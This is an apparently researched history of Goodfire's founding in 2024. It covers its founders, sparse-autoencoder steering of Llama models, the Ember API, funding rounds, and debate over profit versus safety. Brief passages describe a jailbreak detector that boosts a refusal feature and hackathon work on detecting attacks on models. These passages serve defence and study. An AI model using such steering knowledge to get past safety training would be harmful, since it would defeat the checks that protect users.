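# The founding of Goodfire in 2024

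## The three founders and how they met

Goodfire is a San Francisco company that studies what happens inside AI models and builds tools for inspecting and changing them. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that the directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in 2024, with Ho as chief executive, Balsam as chief technology officer and McGrath as chief scientist. Ho and Balsam came from a recruiting-software startup in New York. McGrath came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he had done research similar to Goodfire's.

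The field, mechanistic interpretability, is the study of a neural network's internal workings, as opposed to only its inputs and outputs. A neural network does arithmetic in layers. It takes in text as numbers, each layer transforms the numbers and passes them on, and the last layer produces a prediction, such as the next word. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can read them, but people call such models black boxes because nobody can say what most of the numbers mean.

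Part of the difficulty is that a network has to store many concepts in the same numbers. Goodfire began with Llama 3, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. The version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) carries only 4,096 activations from layer to layer for each word or piece of a word. McGrath explained this in August 2024 on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host, Nathan Labenz, had invested a very small sum in Goodfire. The world holds far more than 4,096 concepts, so many of them have to share activations, and a single neuron (one unit of the network) may respond to several unrelated things. McGrath gave the example of a neuron in an image model that fires for both car wheels and cat ears. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activations that each correspond to one concept, such as a place or a tone of writing.

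Their main tool in 2024 was the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It can be very large: McGrath spoke of one with 3 billion parameters for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and saw no reason why it should not have 12 billion, which would make it bigger than the model itself. The SAE takes in the activations, x, turns them into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. In its common form, training minimises

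‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt version and λ sets the price of using features. The first term rewards a faithful copy and the second rewards leaving most of the list at zero. After training, each entry in the list is active only now and then, and a researcher can look at the passages that set it off and give it a label. The copy is imperfect. When McGrath's team ran the model on rebuilt activations, the model kept a share of its predictive performance somewhere in the mid-nineties per cent, and he pointed out that developers spend a great deal of money on much smaller gains than that. The labels do not always come easily either: Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes features as "often human-understandable", which is a weaker claim than "always".

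Once researchers have found a feature, they can steer the model, which means changing its behaviour by raising or lowering that feature while it runs. Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, gave the best-known demonstration in 2024 with Golden Gate Claude. Its engineers held the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high level, and the model kept mentioning the bridge in its answers.

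### Ho, Balsam and RippleMatch

Ho earned a computer science degree at Yale, where he started RippleMatch with a fellow student, Andrew Myers. The company sold hiring software that matched students and new graduates to job openings and sent them the openings, so employers did not have to post a vacancy on a job board and wait. It grew quickly, and in June 2022 it announced a $45 million funding round led by Goldman Sachs Asset Management (RippleMatch, 2022). It was then reaching candidates at more than 1,500 schools, and its customers included Amazon, eBay and SAP. *RippleMatch*, a page on the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle, lists the company's total funding as $79.9 million and its staff as 501 to 1,000. Ho said that RippleMatch had millions of users and that about a tenth of the Fortune 500 were customers.

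Some published profiles get RippleMatch's early history wrong. Contrary Research, which publishes startup profiles, says Ho and Balsam founded the company together in 2016, with Ho as chief executive. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, also calls them co-founders. But RippleMatch's own 2022 announcement names Myers and Ho as its cofounders, as does UNLEASH's *Recruitment tech platform RippleMatch raises $23.5M* (2021), which also quotes Myers as chief executive. Welcome to the Jungle says Ho started out as president. On The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam called himself a serial early employee and founding engineer, and described RippleMatch as the company Ho had founded. A "founding engineer" is one of the first engineers a startup hires, and the word "founding" probably led to the mistake. The founding year is less certain, since UNLEASH says the company started in a Yale dorm room in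 2015, while Welcome to the Jungle and Contrary Research both give 2016.

Ho left in 2023. In an essay he posted that December, *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (Ho, 2023), he wrote that he left because he was concerned about catastrophic risk from AI. He stayed involved, as Welcome to the Jungle lists him as a board member and adviser from 2023.

Balsam had studied neuroscience before he went to work at startups. At RippleMatch, he led the core platform and machine learning teams, according to Deng (2024) in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he also led the work of adding generative AI to the product, and there he ran into the black-box problem. Engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to the code that caused it, but they had no comparable way to trace a fault in a language model. Because RippleMatch helped employers choose between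 candidates, it had to care whether its software was biased. Balsam said the company could not use large language models for certain applications because it could not give the guarantees about bias that they required.

He first encountered the problem as an engineering nuisance. He became worried about safety as he read more of the research, and he told Labenz he had decided that nothing was worth working on except reducing the risk from AI.

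Balsam had also assumed at first that these systems were too complex inside for anyone to understand. An argument about compression changed his mind. A language model has to predict an enormous body of text with too few parameters to store it word for word, so training favours structures that the model can reuse across many passages. Balsam reasoned that if models learn this way, there must be structure inside them, and it would be odd if researchers could not see any of it. This is a decent argument that structure exists but a weaker one that people can read it, and Balsam half conceded the point when he described the results from Goodfire's first SAEs. Grammatical features, particular nouns and abstract ideas were all mixed together in the same layer, where a person might have expected a tidy hierarchy. He responded that one has to understand the model on its own terms.

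He draws on his neuroscience background when he talks about this. He cited recordings from single neurons in the human brain where researchers had seen a similar mixing of concepts, and said he was increasingly convinced that people would learn something about how they themselves learn from work on artificial networks. He added that artificial and biological neurons differ in many ways.

### McGrath at DeepMind

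McGrath was doing a PhD in applied mathematics and statistics in 2016 when he began to suspect that AI would become important. He turned to machine learning and joined DeepMind's safety team in 2019. His profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says he worked on several topics at DeepMind, including training data and how to evaluate agents. But he says he fell in love with interpretability, and much of his early work in it concerned chess.

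Chess was a sensible choice because AlphaZero had learned it without seeing any human games. DeepMind gave the program the rules and had it play against itself until it was far stronger than any human. If the concepts that human players use still turned up in its activations, they could not have come from imitation. McGrath's view was that some concepts belong to the game itself. A player who doesn't know what a pin is (a piece that cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it) will play badly, whether the player is a person or a program.

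*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tested this with concept probing. The researchers took a concept that people had already defined and could compute for any position, then tried to predict its value from AlphaZero's activations with a simple statistical model, called a probe. They repeated this for versions of the network from different points in training. If a simple probe predicts well, the information must be present in the activations in an accessible form. The researchers reported that probes could recover many human concepts accurately from the trained network. They also tracked the program's choice of openings and found that its opening knowledge developed rapidly around the time many of the human concepts became predictable.

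A well-known weakness of probing is that it can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it to choose a move. The researchers discussed the method's difficulties and, as a second line of evidence, searched the activations directly. They found several patterns that a chess player could interpret, but they could recognise only what people already knew. They closed by asking whether one could go further and learn something new from the program.

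*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) took up that question with a less direct method, because nobody can write a probe for a concept that has no name. The researchers used AlphaZero's training history to pick out complex positions, and looked in the activations for directions that might correspond to concepts behind the program's play. They kept a concept only if another AI agent could learn it from examples, which was their check that it carried usable information, and only if a mathematical comparison of AlphaZero's games with human games suggested that it was new. Since they had no words for the remaining concepts, they turned each one into a set of chess puzzles.

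Four of the world's top grandmasters tried the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then did better on further puzzles about the same concepts. The result is striking, but four players are too few to show much about how well the method would work in general. The explanations they received included part of AlphaZero's own search through possible moves, so it is hard to say how much they improved by grasping the concepts and how much by watching very strong play. The researchers had also considered only concepts with a simple mathematical form, and only one concept for each plan. Still, it is one of the clearer cases of people getting new knowledge out of a network by looking inside it, and Goodfire later made that one of its stated aims.

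McGrath also worked on language models. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), he and his co-authors removed one attention layer at a time from a language model as it completed factual sentences. (An attention layer carries information from earlier words to later ones.) They found that a later attention layer would often make up for part of what the model had lost. This happened even in a model trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and would have been the obvious explanation. The title refers to the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. The finding complicates interpretability research because the natural way to learn what a component does is to remove it and see what breaks, and a component can matter a good deal even if removing it breaks little.

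Sources differ on McGrath's role in setting up interpretability research at DeepMind. Deng, writing for Goodfire, said that McGrath "founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team". Contrary Research calls him a co-founder of the team. Goodfire's website, in a more recent description of the company, refers only to "founding members of interpretability efforts" at DeepMind and OpenAI. McGrath's MATS profile does not describe him as a founder or founding member, and on the podcast he said only that he had joined the safety team and taken up interpretability there. "Founding member" is consistent with all of these accounts, while the unqualified "founded" comes from a press announcement.

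### The meeting

Ho and Balsam decided separately to leave RippleMatch, according to Balsam's account on The Cognitive Revolution. Balsam found the decision very hard because he had built the company's engineering team from the ground up. After making it, he learned that Ho had reached the same conclusion at around the same time, and they gave notice within a week of each other. Contrary Research says that Balsam took time off to catch up on AI research and then approached Ho with the idea of a startup. The two accounts could both be true, since the men may have resigned before they planned a company together. In either case, they still lacked a researcher. Balsam was catching up with the field, and Ho's experience was in building and financing a company.

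McGrath left DeepMind in 2023, still excited about interpretability but unsure what to do with it. His MATS profile gives the date as late 2023. Contrary Research says instead that he left Google in March 2024 to join South Park Commons, a San Francisco community for people with technical backgrounds who are working out what to do next. McGrath is the better authority on when he resigned. March 2024 may be when he joined South Park Commons, which would explain the discrepancy, but that is a guess.

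In a 2024 essay, *Safety as a Scientific Pursuit*, McGrath argued that AI safety research had relied too heavily on theory and that researchers should do more to test their fears against existing systems. The person who shared it on the forum LessWrong, in a link post of the same title, described him as "until recently" at DeepMind. In *Research projects I'm interested in*, a list that began as an appendix to the essay, McGrath proposed learning something new about protein folding from AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. This would apply the approach of the chess project to a harder problem, because chess players have strong intuitions about a position, whereas nobody has much intuition about how a protein folds. McGrath thought a problem that difficult would force researchers to invent better tools.

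McGrath also tried to do some of the work as an individual. He posted a proposal, *Train great open-source sparse autoencoders*, on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly. He asked for $10,000 to find the best way to train SAEs and publish the results, starting with GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. The page shows $4,025 raised.

At South Park Commons, McGrath concluded that he should try to make interpretability useful, and that starting a company was the best way to find out whether it could be. He wrote a document about what an interpretability business might look like. Ho and Balsam, meanwhile, were talking to as many people in the field as they could and describing much the same business. Someone put them in touch with McGrath. When Balsam and McGrath told the story to Labenz, neither said who introduced them or exactly when. Balsam said they found that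 they were thinking about the problem in much the same way and decided to start a company together. McGrath stressed how little their skills overlapped.

The founders told this story to a host who had invested in the company, in the month they announced their first funding. They had reason to make it neat, but other evidence supports its main elements. Ho's essay shows that before the end of 2023 he had left RippleMatch and was looking for an organisation to start, with interpretability software among his ideas. South Park Commons, which became one of Goodfire's investors, includes Goodfire in its list of companies and names all three founders.

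Goodfire's *About Us* compares AI to fire, which can do terrible harm but also let people cook, smelt metal and eventually launch rockets. The company says its goal is "to tame this new fire". The comparison seems to explain the company's name, though Goodfire doesn't explicitly connect the two.

Contrary Research dates the founding to June 2024, while South Park Commons' *Goodfire* gives only the year. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, which the company's blog dates to 17 April 2025, describes that funding round as coming "less than one year after our founding", so the company cannot have been founded before the middle of April 2024. It also cannot have been founded after 15 August 2024, when it announced its seed round, the first sale of shares to investors. Labenz's remarks suggest a date near the middle of that period. He recorded the podcast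 shortly after Meta released the largest Llama 3 model in late July, and he mentioned that he had been talking with the founders for a couple of months while they put the company together. June is therefore a reasonable date, though the legal date of incorporation, which a company filing would give, could be some weeks earlier or later.

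## First hires, first money and first releases

Goodfire announced a $7 million seed round, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners, on 15 August 2024. Deng, who signed the announcement, named six other participating funds: Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures, Mythos Ventures and Bluebirds Capital. Some angel investors (individuals who invest their own money) also took part, but Deng did not name them. Goodfire said it would spend the money on engineers, researchers and its core technology. VentureBeat added that the company aimed to support the largest models that anyone could download. That would be expensive, and Balsam said on The Cognitive Revolution that "a decent amount" of the round would go on computing.

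Nobody outside the company could try the product yet. Deng promised that it would show developers what was happening inside their models and give them precise control over the output, and compared this to brain surgery. Ho extended the comparison in an email to VentureBeat, saying that Goodfire would map which parts of the model's "brain" corresponded to which concepts, show developers which parts caused a problem, and let them strengthen or remove a feature to fix it. The alternatives were to retrain the model, which is expensive, or to keep rewriting the prompt until the answers improved.

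Lightspeed published its own account, *Goodfire: Building Interpretable AI*, the same day. It starts from the idea of "Software 2.0", the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's term for neural networks. Training spreads a network's instructions over billions of parameters, so an engineer cannot correct them one line at a time, and any new training example may affect every parameter. Lightspeed described Goodfire as building an IDE (a program for writing, testing and debugging code) for this kind of software. The firm also expected demand from businesses that would have to explain their models' behaviour to regulators.

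Deng wrote that Goodfire aimed "to mitigate catastrophic risks". Lightspeed's essay doesn't mention this worry of the founders, and comes closest with a reference to "safe and reliable AI". The difference is easy to overstate, because Deng also spent most of the announcement on debugging and mentioned catastrophic risk only in the standard description of the company at the end. He cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one negative consequence from unintended model behaviour. The two aims are compatible, since a tool that helps to explain a chatbot's bad answer might also help to explain something more dangerous.

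The founders' first long interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), came out on 17 August. Labenz told listeners twice about his small investment in Goodfire and called himself "an interested party". He was friendly but asked what customers would pay for, such as a seat on a software tool or a large computation that answered one question. Balsam did not choose between them. He predicted dozens of interpretability companies, with products for regulators, auditors, application developers and AI laboratories, and said Goodfire wanted to be foundational to all of it. The company doesn't seem to have settled on what it would sell. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a later episode with the same two founders, Labenz said that a couple of customers had discovered Goodfire through the first interview.

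### The early team

Myra Deng signed the seed announcement as a "founding member of technical staff" and is the earliest employee named in Goodfire's public record. According to The Org's *Myra Deng*, Deng studied computer science at Columbia, worked as a software engineer and tech lead at the hedge fund Two Sigma, and was a course assistant for AI ethics at Stanford in 2023. Deng later became Goodfire's head of product.

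Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher who had worked at OpenAI, advised Goodfire. Balsam told Labenz about a paper Cammarata had co-written, which showed that a language model could label another model's neurons when given examples of what activated them. Goodfire later used a version of this method to label its features. The seed announcement quotes Cammarata as saying that Goodfire was "the best team" to bring interpretability research into practical use, but only Lightspeed's essay mentions that he advised the company. His praise was therefore less independent than it looked, and VentureBeat repeated it without mentioning the connection. By May 2025 Goodfire had listed him as the first author of a post about editing images, which suggests that he had joined the staff, though it's unclear exactly when.

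The other early names come from the company's papers. Goodfire's September 2024 paper lists McGrath, Balsam, Deng and Ho as its authors. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024), published in December, adds Liv Gorton, Nam Nguyen, Murat Cubuktepe, Akshaj Jain and Thariq Shihipar, and lists all nine authors as affiliated with Goodfire. Gorton had written a paper alone that autumn on a relative of the SAE. The five new authors had joined by December, but some may have been there by September, because the earlier paper also credits "the Goodfire team" with part of the work.

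### The research preview

On the podcast, Balsam had promised a demonstration in which people could talk to a Llama model, look through its features and change them. Goodfire released it on 25 September, less than six weeks later. It looked like an ordinary chat page and ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with an SAE attached at layer 19. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains how it worked.

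The team trained the SAE on activations from a large collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They also tried adding ordinary web text, which gave them a wider range of features, but the features were worse for steering. They then had Claude label each feature by working out what was common to passages that activated it, some strongly and some weakly. To check a label, they gave a language model four passages, only one of which activated the feature, and asked it to pick that one using only the label. The labels often worked, but they were weakest for many of the most influential features. These were active on punctuation or on special markers in the chat, and Claude tended to describe them as features about punctuation, when they probably stored information about the surrounding text.

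A user also needed to know which of the many features were worth changing. For each word the model produced, the preview subtracted the model's average score for all words from its score for that word, then estimated how much each feature had contributed to the difference. Subtracting the average matters because a feature that raises the score of every word does not explain why the model chose this one. The preview listed the features with the largest contributions first.

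When the user moved a feature up or down, the system made up for the SAE's imperfect copying by keeping the error. If D is the step that rebuilds activations from the feature strengths f, then the original activations are

x = D(f) + ε

where ε is whatever the SAE missed. The system changed f to a new list f̃ and put back

x̃ = D(f̃) + ε

The model then ran its remaining layers on x̃ instead of x. The edit preserved whatever the SAE had failed to capture, so errors in the SAE's reconstruction did not themselves damage the model's performance. Users could also block a feature by setting it below zero, a value the SAE never produces by itself.

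Steering worked reliably with some features but did little or nothing with others that looked much the same. The team suspected that the weak features were spread over several layers, so an edit at layer 19 changed only part of them. Raising a single feature was normally enough to add a behaviour, but removing one often meant lowering several similar features together. The paper suggests that the model may have been repairing itself, as in the Hydra effect that McGrath had studied at DeepMind.

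Goodfire announced the preview on LessWrong in a post titled *Play with SAEs on Llama 3*. An early user replied that the range of concepts and the clarity of the labels were impressive, and that the features worked well "as long as you don't turn them up too much".

The Reprogramming AI Models hackathon, held from 22 to 25 November, was based on Goodfire's tools. *Reprogramming AI Models Hackathon*, a page by AISIG, which hosted the event in Groningen in the Netherlands, lists prizes of up to $2,000 and includes McGrath and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda among the experts. Participants could study features, build tools for finding them or design ways to display them, and had to write up their projects as research papers. According to Contrary Research, more than 200 researchers in 15 countries took part, using Goodfire's programming interface to detect attacks on models and to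 make models unlearn hazardous behaviour.

### Ember and the open SAEs

Goodfire launched Ember, its first commercial product, on 23 December 2024. Ember was an API, which let customers' programs send requests to models that Goodfire ran. It offered two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Goodfire named three early users: Rakuten, a Japanese internet company; Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour; and Haize Labs, which looks for ways to make them fail.

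McGrath and colleagues gave a worked example in the paper that accompanied the launch. They wanted the 70-billion-parameter model to talk like a pirate.

The first step was to find the right feature. An Ember user could search the labels, or supply pairs of contrasting conversations and let the software find the features that distinguished them. Another tool, Auto Steer, chose the features and their strengths from a short description of the behaviour. For the example, the researchers used a simpler method, setting the strength of a single feature by hand with a one-line command that takes the feature's identifier and a number. They then asked the model about the Andromeda galaxy and repeated the question at different strengths.

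| Strength | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech |
| About 0.5 | Full pirate style |
| 0.6 | Pirate style, with most facts right but the galaxy's size wrong |
| 1.0 | Pirate style, with many facts wrong and some quantities in nautical units such as knots |
| 1.4 | Pirate style, with every factual claim wrong |

The researchers did not know why the facts went wrong. They had asked Claude to score each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for how well it achieved the pirate style, but not for accuracy. The score stayed high even at a setting of 1.4, where nothing the model said about the galaxy was true. Anyone who relied on that score to choose a setting could easily have picked one that produced false answers. The researchers wrote that people still had to read the outputs.

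Some of Ember's other uses were closer to what a business might want. Contrary Research describes an example in which the user finds features for celebrities and sets them to negative values, after which the model can describe Brad Pitt only as "a very interesting character". Another use was a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Ember would detect a pattern of activity typical of jailbreaks and raise the model's refusal feature only when that pattern appeared. Goodfire said this made the model far more resistant without affecting its performance, speed or cost. Ordinary requests should avoid the side effects of steering as long as the detector rarely mistakes them for jailbreaks.

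Goodfire also used features to classify text. A simple decision tree built on three of them classified the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy. McGrath and colleagues found that smaller, sparser SAEs near the middle of the model were better for steering, and thought that larger ones nearer the beginning or end would probably be better for classification. Ember used the same SAE for both.

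In a safety statement released the same day, McGrath wrote that Goodfire had removed features connected with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, that it filtered user inputs and model outputs, and that safety researchers could apply to study the missing features. According to the accompanying paper, Goodfire removed about 30% of features for the smaller model and 3.5% for the larger. These figures include "dead" features, which never become active, so they do not show how many were harmful. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crime, which the SAEs had learned from the chat data. These measures address misuse of Ember, a much smaller matter than the catastrophic risks in the August announcement. The researchers wrote that the Llama models did not seem capable enough for published SAEs to add meaningfully to those risks, such as the risk from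 biological weapons. They promised to develop safety evaluations as the work grew.

At the launch Goodfire also promised to publish the SAEs themselves, which it did on 10 January 2025. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes one for the 8B model, at layer 19, with an average of 91 features active at a time, and one for the 70B model, at layer 50, with an average of 121. Researchers could now download the SAEs and run them without going through Ember. The 70B SAE was probably the more valuable, because another group had already published SAEs for every layer of a version of the 8B model. The downloads also mattered later because Goodfire has retired the demonstration and its API, according to a note it added to the September paper in February 2026.

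### The claim to be first

In August, Deng wrote that Goodfire's product was the first to apply interpretability research to "practical understanding and editing" of AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire AI raises $7M to demystify AI systems using mechanistic interpretability techniques* reported this as the company's belief, which was appropriately cautious because nobody could try the product. The public had also already talked to Golden Gate Claude, though that demonstration had only one fixed change. McGrath told Labenz that a single edit can be built into a model, and that the harder engineering problem is to serve a model "with all the dials attached", so that each user can change different features.

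In December, Goodfire called Ember "the first hosted mechanistic interpretability API", where "hosted" means that the company runs the model for its users. Contrary Research's profile makes a broader claim, calling Ember the world's first product for conducting mechanistic interpretability research. But the same profile says that Tilde, another interpretability startup founded in 2024, released a tool called Sieve a week before Ember.

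Tilde Research's *Sieve* does not really weaken Goodfire's claim, because Tilde did not host the software as a service. *Sieve* describes a code package that people install on their own machines and use to steer a model with existing SAEs. Its main example stops a model from using regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text) when it writes code. Sieve's one-week lead also means little, because Goodfire's preview had been public since September and hackathon participants had used its API in November.

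The more serious challenge to calling Ember the "first hosted mechanistic interpretability API" comes from universities. Academic researchers had already introduced a shared platform with a hosted API that gave other researchers access to the internals of large models, and people used it for interpretability. Ember added a set of features that Goodfire had already found and labelled, so a developer could start steering without training an SAE first. Goodfire may well have been the first company to sell that, but this is a narrower claim.

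## The case for a company, and the worry about profit

The university researchers built their platform without venture capital, so this kind of work did not require a company. Eric Ho was already leaning towards starting one in December 2023, before he had settled on interpretability. His essay of 14 December sets out eleven business ideas for people worried about catastrophic risk from AI. One is interpretability software. Others include testing and monitoring software for language models, auditing, a security agent that would warn people about scams, and a service that would hire experts to label training data. Ho wrote that he would start an organisation in the new year and hoped to hire around April.

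### Ho's argument

Ho argued mainly that a company with venture capital might grow much faster than a nonprofit, which can grow only as fast as its donors allow. Such a company might also attract people who would not otherwise work on safety. He did not think companies were inherently better than nonprofits or regulation, and he acknowledged that any venture-backed company has a fairly low chance of success. McGrath's experience gives the argument about growth a little support, since his appeal on Manifund drew $4,025 and Goodfire's seed investors put in $7 million. But one researcher's small appeal is weak evidence of what a well-organised nonprofit could have raised.

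A company also needs customers. Ho guessed, by comparison with finance and cybersecurity, that a "mid to high single digit" percentage of all spending on AI would go to risk and compliance. If businesses spent $100 billion on AI, that would be $5 billion to $9 billion. Most of these customers would worry about ordinary failures, such as a chatbot giving bad answers. Ho responded that startups could begin with short-term safety problems and thereby prepare to tackle long-term risks.

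The argument depends heavily on that last step, and Ho gave little support for it. His notes on the individual ideas suggest why it might fail. He thought a monitoring company might catch an early sign of a dangerous capability, but expected its customers to look mostly for "mundane" things. An auditing company would have to compete with nonprofits that did the work for free.

He was also cautious about interpretability, writing that it was "quite early" for the research. He expected demand to grow as more companies needed to explain what their models did, and thought regulators might eventually require such explanations. He imagined a company that would give away downloadable software and make money by selling security, support and other services to large customers. Goodfire instead launched Ember as a service that it ran itself.

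Ho recognized that the work that earned a company money might not serve its mission. He proposed choosing a business where the two overlapped as much as possible. One of his examples, close to his old job, was a company that automated recruiters' phone interviews. It would need to explain its decisions, especially to show that they were not biased, so it would have a commercial reason to do interpretability research. He also accepted that safety work would often make AI more capable or easier to deploy, and he preferred advancing safety and capabilities together to advancing capabilities alone. Someone who wants AI development to slow down would probably not accept that tradeoff.

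### The choice of a public benefit corporation

Ho recommended that a company of this kind become a PBC with the mission of building safe AI. He conceded that a structure with stronger protection for safety might be preferable. But a month earlier, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days after staff and investors pushed for his reinstatement. Ho expected the episode to make it hard for a company with an unusual structure to raise money. He also saw little benefit in such a structure for a company that did not itself pose much catastrophic risk.

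A PBC is a much milder arrangement. In Delaware, where most venture-funded US companies incorporate, a PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose in the charter, but they need not put the purpose first. Courts will generally accept how well-informed directors with no conflict of interest balance these, unless nobody of sound judgement would approve the decision. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose. Shareholders can sue if they think the directors have neglected that purpose, but members of the public cannot. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares.

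The form therefore legally allows directors to turn down a profitable course for the sake of the mission, but doesn't require them to. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire had become a PBC because it wanted to keep AI risk reduction at the centre of its work. The legal form can't guarantee that the company will do so.

### Computing costs and paying customers

When Labenz asked in August 2024 why Goodfire was not a nonprofit, Balsam cited the cost of computing and the value of having paying customers.

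Training an SAE means first running a language model over a large body of text to collect its activations. McGrath said that running the language model accounted for the vast majority of the cost. The team also needed to train many SAEs, because very small differences in their starting conditions could lead to quite different results. So it wrote the activations to disk and reused them. If R is the cost of running the language model over the text and S is the cost of training one SAE, then training n of them costs

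n(R + S)

if the model has to run again each time, but only

R + nS

plus storage if the team saves the activations. McGrath talked about trying 10 or 100 different settings. With 100, the team would avoid 99 runs of the language model.

Storing activations is a burden in itself. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Goodfire. It uses the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which has 32 layers, and assumes that each activation takes 2 bytes. A token is a word or part of a word.

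| What is stored | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One token, one layer | 4,096 activations × 2 bytes | 8,192 bytes |
| A billion tokens, one layer | 8,192 bytes × 1 billion | About 8.2 terabytes |
| A billion tokens, all layers | 8.2 terabytes × 32 | About 262 terabytes |

The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers with 16,384 activations each, so storing the activations from every layer for the same billion tokens would take about 4,100 terabytes. Goodfire might not have needed to store that much, because McGrath expected that once the team had found good settings and wanted an SAE for every layer, it might do better to feed the activations straight into training.

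Goodfire needed a lot of money, but a nonprofit with a rich donor could have paid the same bills without shareholders. On the same podcast, Balsam said that software from the National Deep Inference Fabric, an academic platform for research on large models, had been extremely useful to Goodfire for collecting activations.

Balsam's point about customers is a better argument for a company in particular. He wanted to ground the research in real uses and thought the best way was to make something people would pay for. McGrath added that some methods make a good paper but don't work very well in practice, and that finding this out would help the company decide what to research next. A nonprofit can have users too, but paying customers have a stronger reason to complain or leave when a tool fails.

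But payment measures only how useful a tool is to the buyer. A bank might buy a tool that stops its chatbot from inventing account rules but have no use for one that detects whether a much more powerful model is deceiving its developers.

### Hobbhahn's objection

Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the model-testing group Apollo Research, had raised this problem in a comment on Ho's essay. He wrote that Apollo had spent some time considering whether to be a for-profit or a nonprofit. He thought profitable safety work was possible but hard, because a company could start with good intentions but have a business model that gradually led it away from them.

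Hobbhahn first imagined a company that builds a product only to pay for its safety research. Sooner or later, the company has to choose where to put its best people. It may need them on the product to survive, so it puts them there and leaves research with whatever remains. He thought that investors, status and growth were much more tangible pressures than anything that pushed a company towards safety.

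His other example was a company that sets out to evaluate the most advanced models because they are the most likely to be dangerous. It soon finds that only a few organisations build them, while many businesses use less advanced models and would pay well for tests designed for their own applications. The company can therefore make more money by working on models that are less likely to be dangerous.

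Hobbhahn worried most that each of these decisions would be easy to justify when the company made it. A move towards profit can bring in money and talent that help the mission, so the argument for it is sometimes correct. But a company can keep making that argument until it has some investors who came only for the product and some staff who only want to ship things, and by then it is hard to turn back. He advised founders to be confident that their two goals would still be compatible when things got difficult, to build a culture that could resist commercial pressure, and to take money only from funders who fully understood and accepted the mission.

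Ho agreed, and replied that the fit between business model and mission was critical and that culture and investors had a large effect on how much good an organisation did. He didn't dispute any of Hobbhahn's examples or explain how a company could avoid them. Being a PBC would not help much, because directors can easily defend moving one more researcher from safety to product work as a reasonable balance, and they can defend the next move in the same way.

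Another commenter gave a stronger reply than Ho's. This person argued that Hobbhahn was in effect saying people could do better safety work if they did not have to worry about profit. That was true only for people with another source of money, the commenter said, and most had none because safety research was short of funding. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares a company with an ideally funded nonprofit, but it works less well against Hobbhahn, who was describing how a company might stop doing the work that justified raising the money.

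### The later funding rounds

Ho was right that venture capital could grow quickly. Goodfire announced a $50 million Series A, led by Menlo Ventures, in April 2025. A $150 million Series B, led by B Capital, followed on 5 February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. With the seed round, Goodfire had raised $207 million in about 18 months. It is hard to imagine donors giving that much to one young interpretability group.

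The amounts are evidence only of commercial success. If anything, the valuation adds to Hobbhahn's worry, because investors who buy shares at that price will make a good return only if the company becomes far larger.

Anthropic's part in the Series A is more relevant, because Hobbhahn had told founders to choose funders who understood the mission. Anthropic does its own interpretability research, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the field "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. But Anthropic was one of several investors, and it also sells AI models, so it had commercial reasons to want better tools. Menlo's Deedy Das talked about helping businesses understand and control their AI systems. Anthropic is not among the named investors in the Series B, though the list ends with "and others".

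The Series B announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, also gives some idea of how Goodfire was using the money. The company called itself a research lab "at our roots" and promised to keep investing in basic research. It named Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, as partners. Half of its business was shaping how models behave, and the other half was extracting scientific knowledge from specialised models. One such model had helped it identify signs of Alzheimer's disease.

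This looks similar to Hobbhahn's story of customers with less dangerous models, since most people who worry about catastrophic AI are not worried about a model for detecting Alzheimer's. But McGrath had wanted to learn science from neural networks since his work on chess, so customers may not have pushed Goodfire in that direction.

It is similarly hard to judge whether product work crowded out research. Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast episode with Deng and her colleague Mark Bissell, introduced Goodfire as a company that was shipping programming interfaces and "landing real enterprise deployments". That fits the worry, but it doesn't show how many people worked on products and how many on research. Goodfire had retired Ember's API by then or soon afterwards, so it wasn't stuck with its first product. It also continued to do research plausibly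 connected to safety. In September 2026 Ai2, a nonprofit AI laboratory, described how Goodfire had used Ai2's open training data and tools to trace unwanted behaviour in a model back to individual training examples and then test fixes.

### The approach from OpenAI

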